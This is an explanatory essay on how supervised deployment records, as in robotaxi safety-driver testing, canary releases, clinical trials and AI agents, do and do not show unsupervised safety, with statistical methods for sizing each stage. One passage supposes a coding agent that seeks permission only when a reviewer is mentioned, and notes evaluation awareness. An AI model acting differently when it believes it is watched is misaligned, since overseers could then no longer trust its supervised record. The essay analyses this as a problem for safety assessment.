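# Staged deployment and supervision tiers as evidence for AI system safety

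## What staged deployment is and what it is asked to prove

Staged deployment means putting a new system into use in steps instead of all at once. At each step the developer gives the system somewhat more to do, for more people or with less human help, and looks at the results before deciding on the next. Software companies, drug makers and builders of self-driving cars all work this way, as do developers of AI models and AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf, for instance by editing files or sending messages). The steps limit the damage a bad system can do and produce a record, which the developer then offers as evidence that the system is ready for more. The difficulty is that the record often comes from a period when a person was watching and could step in.

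One such case is the robotaxi service that the carmaker Lucid, the self-driving software company Nuro and the ride-hailing company Uber are preparing in the San Francisco Bay Area with Lucid's Gravity SUV. Between January and November 2026, more than 100 of these cars drove on public roads in San Francisco and Houston. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that each had a human supervisor in the driver's seat. According to Electrek, Uber's employees could hail the cars from April, also with a safety driver. On 24 November the companies announced that they had started testing without a safety driver. They plan to sell rides to the public in the first quarter of 2027.

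Suppose the ten months went well, with few takeovers and no serious crash. The companies then know how the cars performed with a supervisor ready to take the wheel, but they need to know how the cars will perform with nobody there. The supervised record doesn't establish that, because the supervisors may have prevented some crashes.

### Exposure and supervision

A developer can restrict a system by limiting its exposure, which is the amount of real use it gets, measured in miles, requests, patients or actions. The developer can also assign a supervisor, a person who watches the system and can stop, correct or veto what it does. A supervision tier is a defined level of that oversight. A promotion is any decision to move the system to wider exposure or a lighter tier.

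A canary release changes only exposure. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* defines the practice as making a change live in only part of a service, for a limited time, and evaluating how it does there. A small share of the traffic goes to the new version while the rest stays on the old one, and nobody approves individual requests. Using a safety driver adds supervision without limiting exposure, so the company can drive any number of miles while the person in the seat provides the protection.

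As a drug moves from clinical trials to general use, more people take it and supervision decreases. According to *Step 3*, the US Food and Drug Administration's guide to clinical research, phase 1 enrolls 20 to 100 people under close monitoring, and phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000. After approval, most patients take the drug at home, without researchers observing them.

Limits on exposure can also be used on the road without a supervising driver. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox builds a car with no steering wheel, so nobody inside could take over the driving. US regulators approved it for paid rides in July 2026, and Funk (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, reports that Zoox may deploy at most 2,500 of these cars over two years while it works to prove the technology safe. The cap doesn't limit how far each car drives, so it bounds exposure only loosely.

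Increasing exposure and reducing supervision should be kept apart because they require different extrapolations. When a company moves a canary from 1% of requests to 10%, the new requests mostly resemble the old ones and meet the same software in the same conditions. Things can still go wrong, largely through rare events that the first 1% was too small to contain. When a company takes the driver out of a car, the earlier record reflects the software and the driver together, so more supervised miles help much less in predicting how the software will perform alone.

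The Lucid step looks fairly clean on this count. The fleet had a little over 100 cars before and after, so fleet growth wouldn't explain a rise in crashes. But the companies changed other things at the same time. The driverless tests begin in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, and Kothari notes that all the cars in them have hardware and software upgrades over the earlier phase. The upgrades presumably make the cars better, but they also mean that part of the record comes from an older version of the car, and someone has to argue that it applies to the new one.

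### The supervision tiers

Names for the tiers vary from field to field, but most arrangements come close to one of these:

- Approval of every action. An email program drafts a reply, and nothing goes out until its owner has read the draft and pressed send.
- Live monitoring. A driver on a motorway turns on cruise control, and the car holds its speed by itself while the driver watches the road with a foot near the brake.
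- Review afterwards. A spam filter moves messages the moment they arrive. Days later the owner looks through the junk folder and rescues an invoice.
- No live oversight. A lift carries people up and down all day with no attendant, and an engineer comes when it breaks or when a service is due.

Real systems often mix these tiers. An AI agent might need approval to delete files but not to read them, or one person might monitor several vehicles from a control room. A reviewer therefore learns little from a tier's name without also knowing how many systems each supervisor watches, which actions they see, and how many seconds they have to react.

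It helps to ask what happens if the supervisor dozes off. Under approval of every action, the system waits. Under live monitoring it carries on, and whatever it was about to do, it does. People use the phrase "human in the loop" for both, although inattention causes a delay in one and possibly a crash in the other. (An approver who clicks yes to everything is awake and gives no protection either, so this advantage depends on real reading.)

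The tiers also produce different logs. When a supervisor must approve every action, the log records what the system proposed and what the supervisor refused, but refused proposals are never carried out, so nobody learns how bad the consequences would have been. Live monitoring produces a log of interventions, in which the supervisor stopped, corrected or replaced what the system was doing, plus any harm the supervisor didn't prevent. When review happens afterwards, each error has had its full effect before a person sees it. That log comes closest to showing how the system behaves on its own, but collecting it also allows the most damage.

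### Two purposes that can pull apart

A stage should limit harm while people know little about the system, and it should produce evidence for the next decision. US drug law separates these two aims. *General principles of the IND submission* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the federal rule on applications to test a new drug in people, gives the FDA the objective of protecting the safety and rights of subjects in all phases. For phases 2 and 3 only, it adds the objective of helping to ensure that the science is good enough to judge whether the drug is effective and safe. According to LegalFix's *General principles of the IND submission*, review of these later phases also includes the likelihood that a trial will yield data fit to support approval. A phase 1 trial can therefore meet the FDA's objective for that phase and still provide little evidence about whether the drug should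 go on sale.

Google describes a canary as serving both purposes at once, since it lets engineers find defects quickly with little effect on the service. That holds for a well-chosen canary. An engineer who releases a change to a handful of users in the quietest hour of the night protects nearly everyone, but learns hardly anything when the change passes. Google points out that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, and that a handful of queries gives no useful signal about a service that handles many different kinds.

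Supervision can produce the same result in a less obvious way. Call a system error hazardous if it would cause harm when nobody intervened. Suppose one test car makes a hazardous error every 1,000 miles and another makes one every 25,000 miles, and each drives 50,000 miles with a supervisor who catches every error. The first car makes about 50 hazardous errors and the second about two, but both finish with zero crashes. The supervision protected people perfectly in both cases, but the crash count is worthless as evidence because it doesn't reflect a 25-fold difference in hazardous errors. Only the interventions could show that difference, and only if someone recorded them properly.

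A developer could get the cleanest evidence by launching to everyone without supervision and counting the injuries, but stages exist to avoid those injuries, so this is not an argument against good supervisors. The person designing a stage has to work out separately how much harm it could let through and what anyone will know at the end of it, because a stage that limits harm well may still provide little evidence.

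### The safety case, and where the record enters it

The safety case is the document that is supposed to connect the record to the decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the British nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Part of the reasoning was that a regulator can set the goal, but the people who build and run the plant are better placed to work out how to meet it and should have to show that they have met it.

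A safety case has four parts: scope, objective, argument and evidence. The scope is the set of conditions in which the argument holds. For a driverless car, these might be a specific software version, four named cities, speeds up to 45 mph and nobody at the wheel. The objective defines "safe enough", perhaps as crashing no more often than a human driver. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, and the evidence supports those claims. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

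The supervised record is the log of exposure, interventions and harms from the time when a supervisor was present. It is one kind of evidence, alongside simulations, formal proofs and expert judgement, and like them it needs an argument linking it to the claim it supports. California now requires both the record and the argument. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules in April 2026, and the trade magazine Automotive Fleet sets out the permit criteria. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy commercially. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, and the manufacturer must also prepare a structured safety case.

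A fleet of 100 cars can cover 50,000 miles in a few days, at 500 miles per car. A 50,000-mile rule therefore looks more like an entry requirement than proof of safety, and most of the evidence has to come from the safety case. Nuro seems to be planning accordingly. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid's robotaxis will debut in the Bay Area in 2026* quotes Uber as saying that Nuro will lead work on a "comprehensive safety case across dozens of categories", with simulation among the methods.

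A robotaxi's driving record supports different safety arguments depending on whether a supervisor was in the car. Buhl and colleagues distinguish a control argument, which holds that measures around the system prevent it from causing serious harm, from a trustworthiness argument, which holds that the system reliably doesn't cause such harm. They write about the most capable general-purpose AI models, but the distinction also applies to robotaxis. Ten uneventful months with a supervisor in the seat are decent evidence for a control argument, in which the supervisor is the control. Without the supervisor, the developer needs either a trustworthiness argument or some other control. The supervised miles may still help, but they support the new argument less directly.

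The scope of the case should list which changes to the system or its setting require an updated case, and the loss of the supervisor surely belongs on that list. Habli and colleagues argue more broadly that partly automated tasks such as driving or diagnosis have often relied on human oversight as a central safety measure, so handing the whole task to the machine upsets long-established engineering standards. The case also stays open after promotion. If it rests on an estimated success rate for some safeguard, Buhl and colleagues want the developer to track the actual rate in use, which may contradict the estimate.

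Safety cases have serious critics. Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking and that they can become mere paperwork, as a review found after Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft in 2006. A developer could write a long safety case based on a weak supervised record. But the developer must still explain in writing why miles driven with a supervisor are evidence of how the system will perform without one, and a reviewer can then challenge that reasoning.

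### Three fields side by side

The table compares the fields that supply most of the practical experience with stages. In the clinical row, the claim after phase 3 follows the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), under which phase 3 studies are meant to support an overall judgement of benefit against risk and provide a basis for the drug's labelling.

| Field | What gets exposure | Who watches | What stops the stage | What people take a pass to show | Source |
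|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary release | A small share of live traffic | Automatic monitoring, which compares the new version with the old | An error rate too far from the old version's, which leads to a pause and rollback | The change can go to everyone | Google |
| Clinical trial | 20 to 100 people in phase 1, 300 to 3,000 in phase 3 | Trial staff, closely in phase 1; FDA reviewers, through reports | An FDA order to delay or stop, called a clinical hold | Early phases: more people can try the drug. Phase 3: its benefits outweigh its risks for the labelled use | FDA, Code of Federal Regulations |
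| Safety-driver testing | Test vehicles on public roads, for at least 50,000 miles in California if light | The safety driver, live | The driver takes over in traffic; the company or regulator can halt the programme | The vehicle is ready for tests with no driver | Automotive Fleet |

The fields differ in what they compare the new system with. A canary runs beside the unchanged version, and a drug developer needs adequate data from two large, controlled trials before applying for approval. Safety-driver testing has no built-in comparison of that kind. The test cars' crash rate can be compared with that of ordinary human drivers, but a lower rate could be due to either the driving software or the trained person at the wheel.

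## Stating the claim: how a supervised record differs from unsupervised behaviour

A reviewer with a supervised record in hand needs a number that isn't in it: how often the system will cause harm when nobody can step in. The crash count is the starting point. Some of the recorded harms may be the supervisor's doing, and the reviewer should take those out. The harms that the supervisor prevented have to go in. A system running alone may also get into situations that it never met under supervision, and the harm it does there needs a term of its own:

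> unsupervised harm rate = (observed harms − harms the supervisor caused + would-be harms the supervisor prevented) ÷ exposure + rate of harm in situations supervised operation never reaches

Suppose a test fleet drives 1,000,000 miles with safety drivers and has two crashes. In one of them, the safety driver took the wheel unnecessarily and hit a parked van that the software would have avoided. The drivers also intervened 400 other times, and engineers reviewing those interventions conclude that 1% of them, or four, prevented a crash. The estimated crash rate without safety drivers is therefore (2 − 1 + 4) ÷ 1,000,000, or 5 crashes per million miles, compared with the 2 per million in the log.

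Most of the 5 per million comes from the engineers' estimate of 1%. If the true share were 0.25%, the result would be 2 per million, and the raw crash count would be right by coincidence. If the share were 3%, the result would be 13 per million.

The estimate still lacks the last term, and the supervised miles contain no information about it. If a driverless car spends 1% of its miles in situations that a safety driver would have kept it out of, and crashes there once every 1,000 miles, that adds 10 crashes per million miles and triples the estimate. (Strictly, the 5 then applies only to the other 99% of miles, but this barely changes the total.) Both figures are invented, and nothing in the log would rule out a value ten times larger or smaller for either.

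Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published figures for part of the equation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports 20 actual contacts with other road users or objects in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them driven with a trained operator in the seat. It adds 27 contacts that, according to simulation, would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Including these raises the rate from 3.3 to 7.7 contacts per million miles, though many of the contacts were trivial, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. The total still includes any contacts that an operator may have caused. It does not cover the equation's last term, because the simulations run for only a few seconds after each takeover. Waymo's cars had also driven 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel, with one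 contact. The estimated rate implies about half a contact over that distance, so the driverless miles were too few to test the estimate.

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a robotics experiment that ran every task twice, which no road test can do. A robot controller attempted 200 simulated kitchen scenes alone, then attempted the same scenes while an AI model watched through the cameras and could reword the instructions or briefly take over the arm. If each failed task counts as a harm, the supervised record shows 59 harms. The controller had succeeded alone in 11 of those scenes, and in 37 others it had failed alone but succeeded under supervision. It therefore failed 59 − 11 + 37 = 85 scenes when working alone.

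The sum is true by definition, and the experiment measures its terms. The failure rate was 29.5% with the supervisor and 42.5% without. Even with both runs, it's hard to say what the supervisor achieved. In ten of the 37 rescues it neither changed an instruction nor took over, and a control run that only repeated the original instruction solved nine of those ten. A developer who had only the supervised log would know neither the 11 nor the 37.

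### Interventions cut off outcomes

Suppose a safety driver brakes as the car approaches a boy on a scooter. The car may have been about to brake by itself half a second later, or it may not have detected him at all. In both cases, the log records one intervention and no crash. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. To find out whether it was, someone has to use data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what the system would have done without it, for instance by running a simulation called a counterfactual replay.

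Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes data in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes people can observe. Its example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released the defendant, so nobody can check predictions about the people kept in jail. Medical researchers encountered the same problem earlier and called it verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If only patients who look ill get the definitive test, doctors will misjudge the accuracy of the first, cheaper test.

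D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains how much a record of this kind can still show. He advised a small-loans company that wanted to automate its lending. When loan officers had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment data showed who was right. When the officers had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment data. Without further assumptions, an evaluator can only put bounds on the system's performance, and the gap between those bounds grows with the share of cases that the human blocked and the system would have allowed.

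The same reasoning applies to the 400 interventions. The first part of the equation gives 1 crash per million miles if none of them would have ended in a crash, and 401 if all of them would have. The log is consistent with any figure in that range, and only the engineers' judgement or their simulator narrows it to 5.

One might hope to avoid such judgements with statistics, by finding similar moments in which the driver did not intervene and seeing how those turned out. That needs two assumptions, and supervision tends to break both:

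- The moments the driver interrupted must be no more dangerous than the moments that look the same in the log. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that this becomes a problem when the human sees more than the data contain. The driver may have braked because the boy was looking at his phone, which no sensor recorded.
- Every kind of moment must have some chance of running its course. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely reasonable, because people always block the most obvious cases. If every safety driver brakes every time a car heads for a child, there are no uninterrupted examples to compare with.

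A developer can loosen the second constraint on purpose. D'Amour describes a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which evaluators randomly assign cases to two sets of human decision-makers, such as loan officers with different rules. Pooling data from both sets gives tighter bounds on how the AI system would perform alone than data from either set. For an agent that sorts invoices, a company could try this by telling half its supervisors to let doubtful but reversible actions through. A company testing self-driving cars can't do the same, because telling half its safety drivers to brake late would endanger people.

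These methods also assume that the outcome of one case doesn't depend on the decision in another. That is often reasonable for loans, but in driving or any long task, an intervention also determines the situation the system faces next.

### Corrections return the system to familiar situations

A delivery robot tends to drift to the left, and each time it does, its supervisor nudges it back to the middle of the pavement. After a month, the robot has an excellent record of staying there. Without the supervisor, it would eventually roll off the kerb and have to navigate traffic, which it has never done.

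*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) works out how much errors can compound when a program leaves the situations it was tested in. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert, such as a person steering a car in a racing game. Engineers test the program in the situations the expert gets into and find that it chooses a wrong action at an average rate of ε per step. Then it runs alone for T steps. If errors never led to more errors, the expected number would be Tε. But one error can take the program somewhere the expert never went, where the tested error rate no longer applies, and the program may go on choosing wrongly until the run ends. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the result in its usual form, which is that the program's expected total loss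 exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, separate errors add up to an average of 0.1 per run, while the ceiling is 100² × 0.001 = 10. Some tasks do reach the ceiling. Since the error rate is an average over the steps, all the risk can fall on the first step, so that the program makes a wrong first move in a tenth of its runs and copies the expert perfectly in the rest. If the wrong move leads to mistakes at all 100 steps, the average over all runs is 10. Ross and colleagues take a milder case from Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. With the same error rate, it makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps when it has to build on its own outputs. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the total for separate errors to 0.2 and the ceiling to 40.

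The theorem rests on assumptions that a reviewer should check before quoting it:

- Each step costs between 0 and 1, so the 10 means ten wrong steps, which may or may not include a crash.
- The error rate comes from the expert's situations. A supervised system chooses its own actions, so the match with a supervised record is only approximate. It is closest when the supervisor corrects every error at once, because the system then never gets far from where the supervisor would have been.
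- Nobody corrects the program during the run, and the theorem assumes nothing about its ability to recover. That is why the result is a worst case.

The total excess cost grows linearly in T only when recovery is quick. If an expert could take over after any single wrong action and get back on course at an extra cost of at most u, the total excess would be at most uTε, which for u = 3 and the numbers above is 0.3 instead of 10. But ε here has to be the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into, and a supervised record doesn't contain that rate, because the supervisor kept ending those situations.

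Later theory is more encouraging about training than about testing. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with a suitable training method and enough demonstrations, total error need only grow in proportion to task length, under conditions such as a deterministic expert whom the program is in principle able to copy. But if a reviewer uses a measured error rate per step to infer the total error over a whole run, the worst case in the paper's analysis is still quadratic. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are quantities such as a steering angle, instead of choices from a list, error can grow exponentially with task length, even in systems that look benign. This result holds for certain families of problems and doesn't imply that every robot behaves this way.

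Direct evidence for language models comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which gave models a simple task, looking up numbers and keeping a running total, and altered the history of their earlier answers. The more mistakes were inserted into the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. With a fully corrected history, which is roughly what a diligent supervisor provides, accuracy stayed much higher. Models that reason before they answer were not affected by earlier mistakes, so this mechanism may matter little for current models in tasks this simple.

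*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent's early errors can spread through its environment as well as its chat history, and that later actions may not be able to reverse them. Even a model that reasons well about its past mistakes can't read a file it has deleted. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats constant, independent error per step as a useful starting assumption that real runs often violate. It cites a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed, and it rarely recovered. If a supervisor steps in at the first sign of trouble, the record won't show runs like these.

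Supervised runs also tend to be short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a human intervenes. At an error rate of 0.001, ten separate runs of ten steps have a combined worst case of 1 wrong step, while one unbroken run of 100 steps has a worst case of 10. Both take 100 steps in total, so a record that counts only actions would not show the difference.

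### Different tasks, different people, a different system

Developers often give supervised systems easier work without meaning to. For example, a hospital tests a delivery robot on weekdays from nine to five, when its supervisors work. Once the robot runs alone, it also works at night, when the corridors are dark and the cleaners have left their trolleys out. More daytime testing cannot fill that gap, which belongs in the last term of the equation.

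Developers may also design a system to rely on its supervisor. Suppose a warehouse robot stops and calls for help whenever it can't identify an object, and in a year it calls 3,000 times and damages nothing. When the company removes the supervisor, it has to decide whether the robot should stand still in such cases and block the aisle or act on its best guess, and the supervised year contains no examples of either.

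Other people respond to the supervisor too. A woman waiting at a crossing looks at the person in the driver's seat of a test car, gets a nod, and walks. When the seat is empty, she hesitates, starts, then stops, and the car encounters a pedestrian who behaves unlike those in its supervised record. Removing the supervisor could instead make such encounters safer if people keep a wider distance from a car with nobody in it.

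Supervisors introduce errors of their own, as the driver who hit the parked van did. In the kitchen experiment, the AI supervisor had taken over the arm in nine of the 11 scenes that the controller lost under supervision. Shen and colleagues also tested an older supervising program, built for a different controller. On 50 scenes, it rescued three of the controller's 20 failures and spoiled four of its 30 successes, so the supervised record made the controller look slightly worse than it was. They also derive a condition for when supervision helps, which becomes harder to meet as the system improves. When a system completes 99% of its tasks and the supervisor rescues half of the failures, supervision does net harm if it spoils more than about one success in 200. A supervised record can therefore make a system look better or worse than it is, although for a new system supervision probably prevents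 more harms than it causes.

The system may also detect the supervision. For example, a coding agent might ask permission before changing a shared file only when its instructions mention a reviewer. In AI models, this overlaps with evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to say, that it is being tested or watched. Detection is a problem for the equation because every term in the brackets assumes that the system would have chosen the same actions without supervision.

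### When a supervised record does transfer

The supervised harm rate is a fair estimate of the unsupervised one when interventions are rare, recovery is quick, and the tasks and the system stay the same.

When interventions are rare, the range of possible answers is narrow. With three interventions in the million miles instead of 400, the first part of the estimate lies between 1 and 4 crashes per million under any assumption about those interventions. But a low count is reassuring only if it reflects few hazardous errors, since a drowsy supervisor also seldom intervenes. The catch rate, the share of hazardous errors that the supervisor stops in time, must therefore be measured separately. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, notes that fewer interventions don't necessarily mean improvement if failures increase. It also recommends logs that separate human from autonomous control. If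 a robot misses a mug, gets help from a remote operator and then finishes the task autonomously, the run still counts as assisted.

"The same tasks" means the same places, hours and run lengths, with other people behaving in the same way. "The same system" means the same software and hardware, with the same rules for when to stop and ask. Public crash statistics often don't compare the same system on the same tasks. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco and finds a lower crash rate for Waymo's driverless cars than for the supervised cars of all companies together. The paper suggests that this is because the supervised group probably mixed mature systems with less mature ones, rather than because removing the safety driver made the cars safer. Lucid's supervised and driverless robotaxi tests also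 differ in both tasks and system, since the driverless tests began in new cities with upgraded hardware and software.

Quick recovery is the hardest condition to check from a supervised record. A developer can count interventions and compare lists of tasks and software versions, but can't see whether the system would recover from its own errors if a careful supervisor stops it first. The little evidence available comes from small errors that the supervisor noticed but let run because nothing was at stake, such as a car drifting towards the line and coming back, or an agent opening the wrong file and closing it again. Most logs omit these errors because nobody intervened and they had no consequences.

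## Working out how much exposure each stage needs

Planners must decide how long each stage should run. The calculation is simplest for a system that works unsupervised and does not change or fail during the stage. Supervision complicates the calculation, but no argument about supervisors can justify a stage that is too short even in this simple case.

### The rule of three

A company's delivery robot makes 300 trips without a failure. If the robot fails on 1% of its trips, the chance of 300 clean trips in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher failure rate the chance is smaller. A robot that fails on at least 1% of its trips would therefore fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

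For n trials without a failure, the bound is the failure rate p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which is why people call this the rule of three. Three thousand trips without a failure give a bound of one in a thousand, and three million give one in a million.

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that this particular robot is good. If a company tests only bad robots, every robot that passes is a bad one that got lucky.

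The rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk and that the trials are independent. Suppose a coding agent takes 300,000 actions in 3,000 sessions and never deletes the wrong file. Counting actions gives an upper bound of one wrong deletion per 100,000 actions. But if the agent tends to misunderstand whole sessions, the sessions are the real trials, and the bound is only one bad session in 1,000.

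A planner should also ask how likely a good system is to pass. A robot that fails on 0.1% of trips is ten times better than the 1% bound, yet it has only a 74% chance of making 300 clean trips. For a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the bound. The company can allow one failure if it runs a longer stage. The 3 in the rule then becomes 4.7, so 474 trips with at most one failure support the same 1% bound, and the 0.1% robot passes 92% of the time. The company has to choose between these rules before the stage begins, because extending the test only after seeing a failure gives a bad robot two chances to pass.

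### What rare harms demand

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, its developer would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

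The required distance is much shorter for more common harms. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so showing that a system matches them takes about 3.9 million injury-free miles or 1.6 million crash-free miles. If California's minimum of 50,000 test miles for light vehicles were all crash-free, the upper bound on the crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 30 times the human rate.

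These figures are useful because they are best-case. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, one of the researchers who later reworked the RAND problem argues for checking whether a claim would hold even if nothing ever changed and all the evidence were relevant. Companies still claim great safety on far too little evidence, and this check shows that the evidence is insufficient.

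Engineers had faced the same problem in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

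Testing would still take too long if developers fixed each bug as it appeared and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on the debugging histories of six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a version of the limit that is easier to use when planning a stage. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance is 91% for the next 100 hours, but only 50% for the next 1,000 and 9% for the next 10,000.

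In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini reject a claim others had attributed to them, that testing can never support a failure probability below some fixed number such as one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and the budget. Simulation has made huge numbers of trials feasible, but the weak point is then the simulator itself, including whether it would detect a failure.

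### Adding what people knew before the test

By the time a car goes on the road, its engineers have run simulations, checked the emergency braking and seen how similar designs turned out. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test record. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as the car covers more test miles.

Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. An engineer might defend the statement "I'm 90% sure this car meets its design goal", but not a full probability curve over all possible failure rates. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of that curve. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend and assumes the worst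 about the rest.

In their main example, the company wants to claim that its car is at least as safe as a human driver, with 95% confidence. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The assessor states a partial belief. The design goal is a death rate 100 times lower than the human one, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets it. The assessor says nothing about how bad the car might be if it doesn't.
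2. The method looks for the worst prior that fits this belief. With no deaths in the record, it puts the 90% exactly at the design goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. A car just above the human rate makes the claim false, but it also gets through a clean test more often than any other unacceptable car would.
3. The assessor updates that prior with the record.

If θ is the prior confidence, ε the design goal and p the rate in the claim, the update gives:

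> confidence after n clean miles = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

After 69 million miles, a car at the design goal would have a clean record 99% of the time, and a car at the human rate would have one 47% of the time. This makes the confidence (0.9 × 0.99) ÷ (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47), which is 95%. The company needs 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million.

That saving comes from the prior. With 10% prior confidence instead of 90%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. At 50% it is 273 million, about the same as the rule of three gives. At 95% no miles are needed, because the assessor already has the confidence the claim requires. If the assessor says 90% when the evidence supports only 10%, the 69 million miles justify a confidence of 19%.

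The analysis is conservative only about the part of the prior that the assessor left open, so it does not protect against a bad choice of θ. Littlewood and Strigini's earlier warning still applies, because very strong claims after a modest test require very strong prior beliefs, and those beliefs need their own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods.

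A single death greatly increases the number of miles required. For the stronger claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, with the same 90% prior, the formula requires about 186 million miles if there are no deaths and 3.88 billion if there is one, about 20 times as many. This is because the death changes the worst prior, which now puts the 90% at the best rate that the assessor considers physically possible. A death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it counts very heavily against the car. Assessors also can't reuse the worst prior from one question for another. Zhao and colleagues show that doing so gives results that look cautious but are too optimistic.

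*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if the assessor suspects that test outcomes are correlated, more failure-free runs can eventually lower confidence in the bound. A very long clean run fits a reliable system, but it also fits a system whose successes come in long clusters, in which case the later runs add little evidence. This doesn't happen if the assessor gives the software some chance of having no faults at all. The paper describes that assumption as plausible for a simple reactor protection system, but few people would say the same of a large AI model.

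### Letting each stage set the size of the next

A planner often has a more modest question than whether a system meets a lifetime target, namely whether the next stage is likely to pass without an accident. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, build a method for staged deployment around it. They call it confidence bootstrapping: some initial confidence justifies a little operation, and a clean record from that justifies more. Their rule is:

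> exposure that the record covers = k × clean exposure so far

The multiplier k depends on how confident the assessor was at the start and how confident the assessor wants to be about the next stage. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the system has no dangerous design faults. As before, the method assigns the other 10% to the failure rate that lowers confidence the most. This is a middling rate, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed already and one with a very low rate would get through the next stage too. If the next stage is five times as long as the record, the worst case is a system that had a 69% chance of a clean record but has only a 16% chance of getting through the next stage without an accident. Weighing this case against the possibility that the system has no dangerous faults gives 94% confidence that the next stage will be free of accidents.

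The table shows the prior confidence that an assessor needs for different multipliers.

| Next stage, as a multiple of the clean record | Prior needed for 90% confidence of no accident | For 95% | For 99% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% | Bishop and colleagues |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% | Bishop and colleagues |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% | Bishop and colleagues |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% | Bishop and colleagues |
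| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% | Bishop and colleagues |

In the bottom row, the prior is nearly as high as the required confidence, so the record adds almost nothing. The record helps most when the next stage is short.

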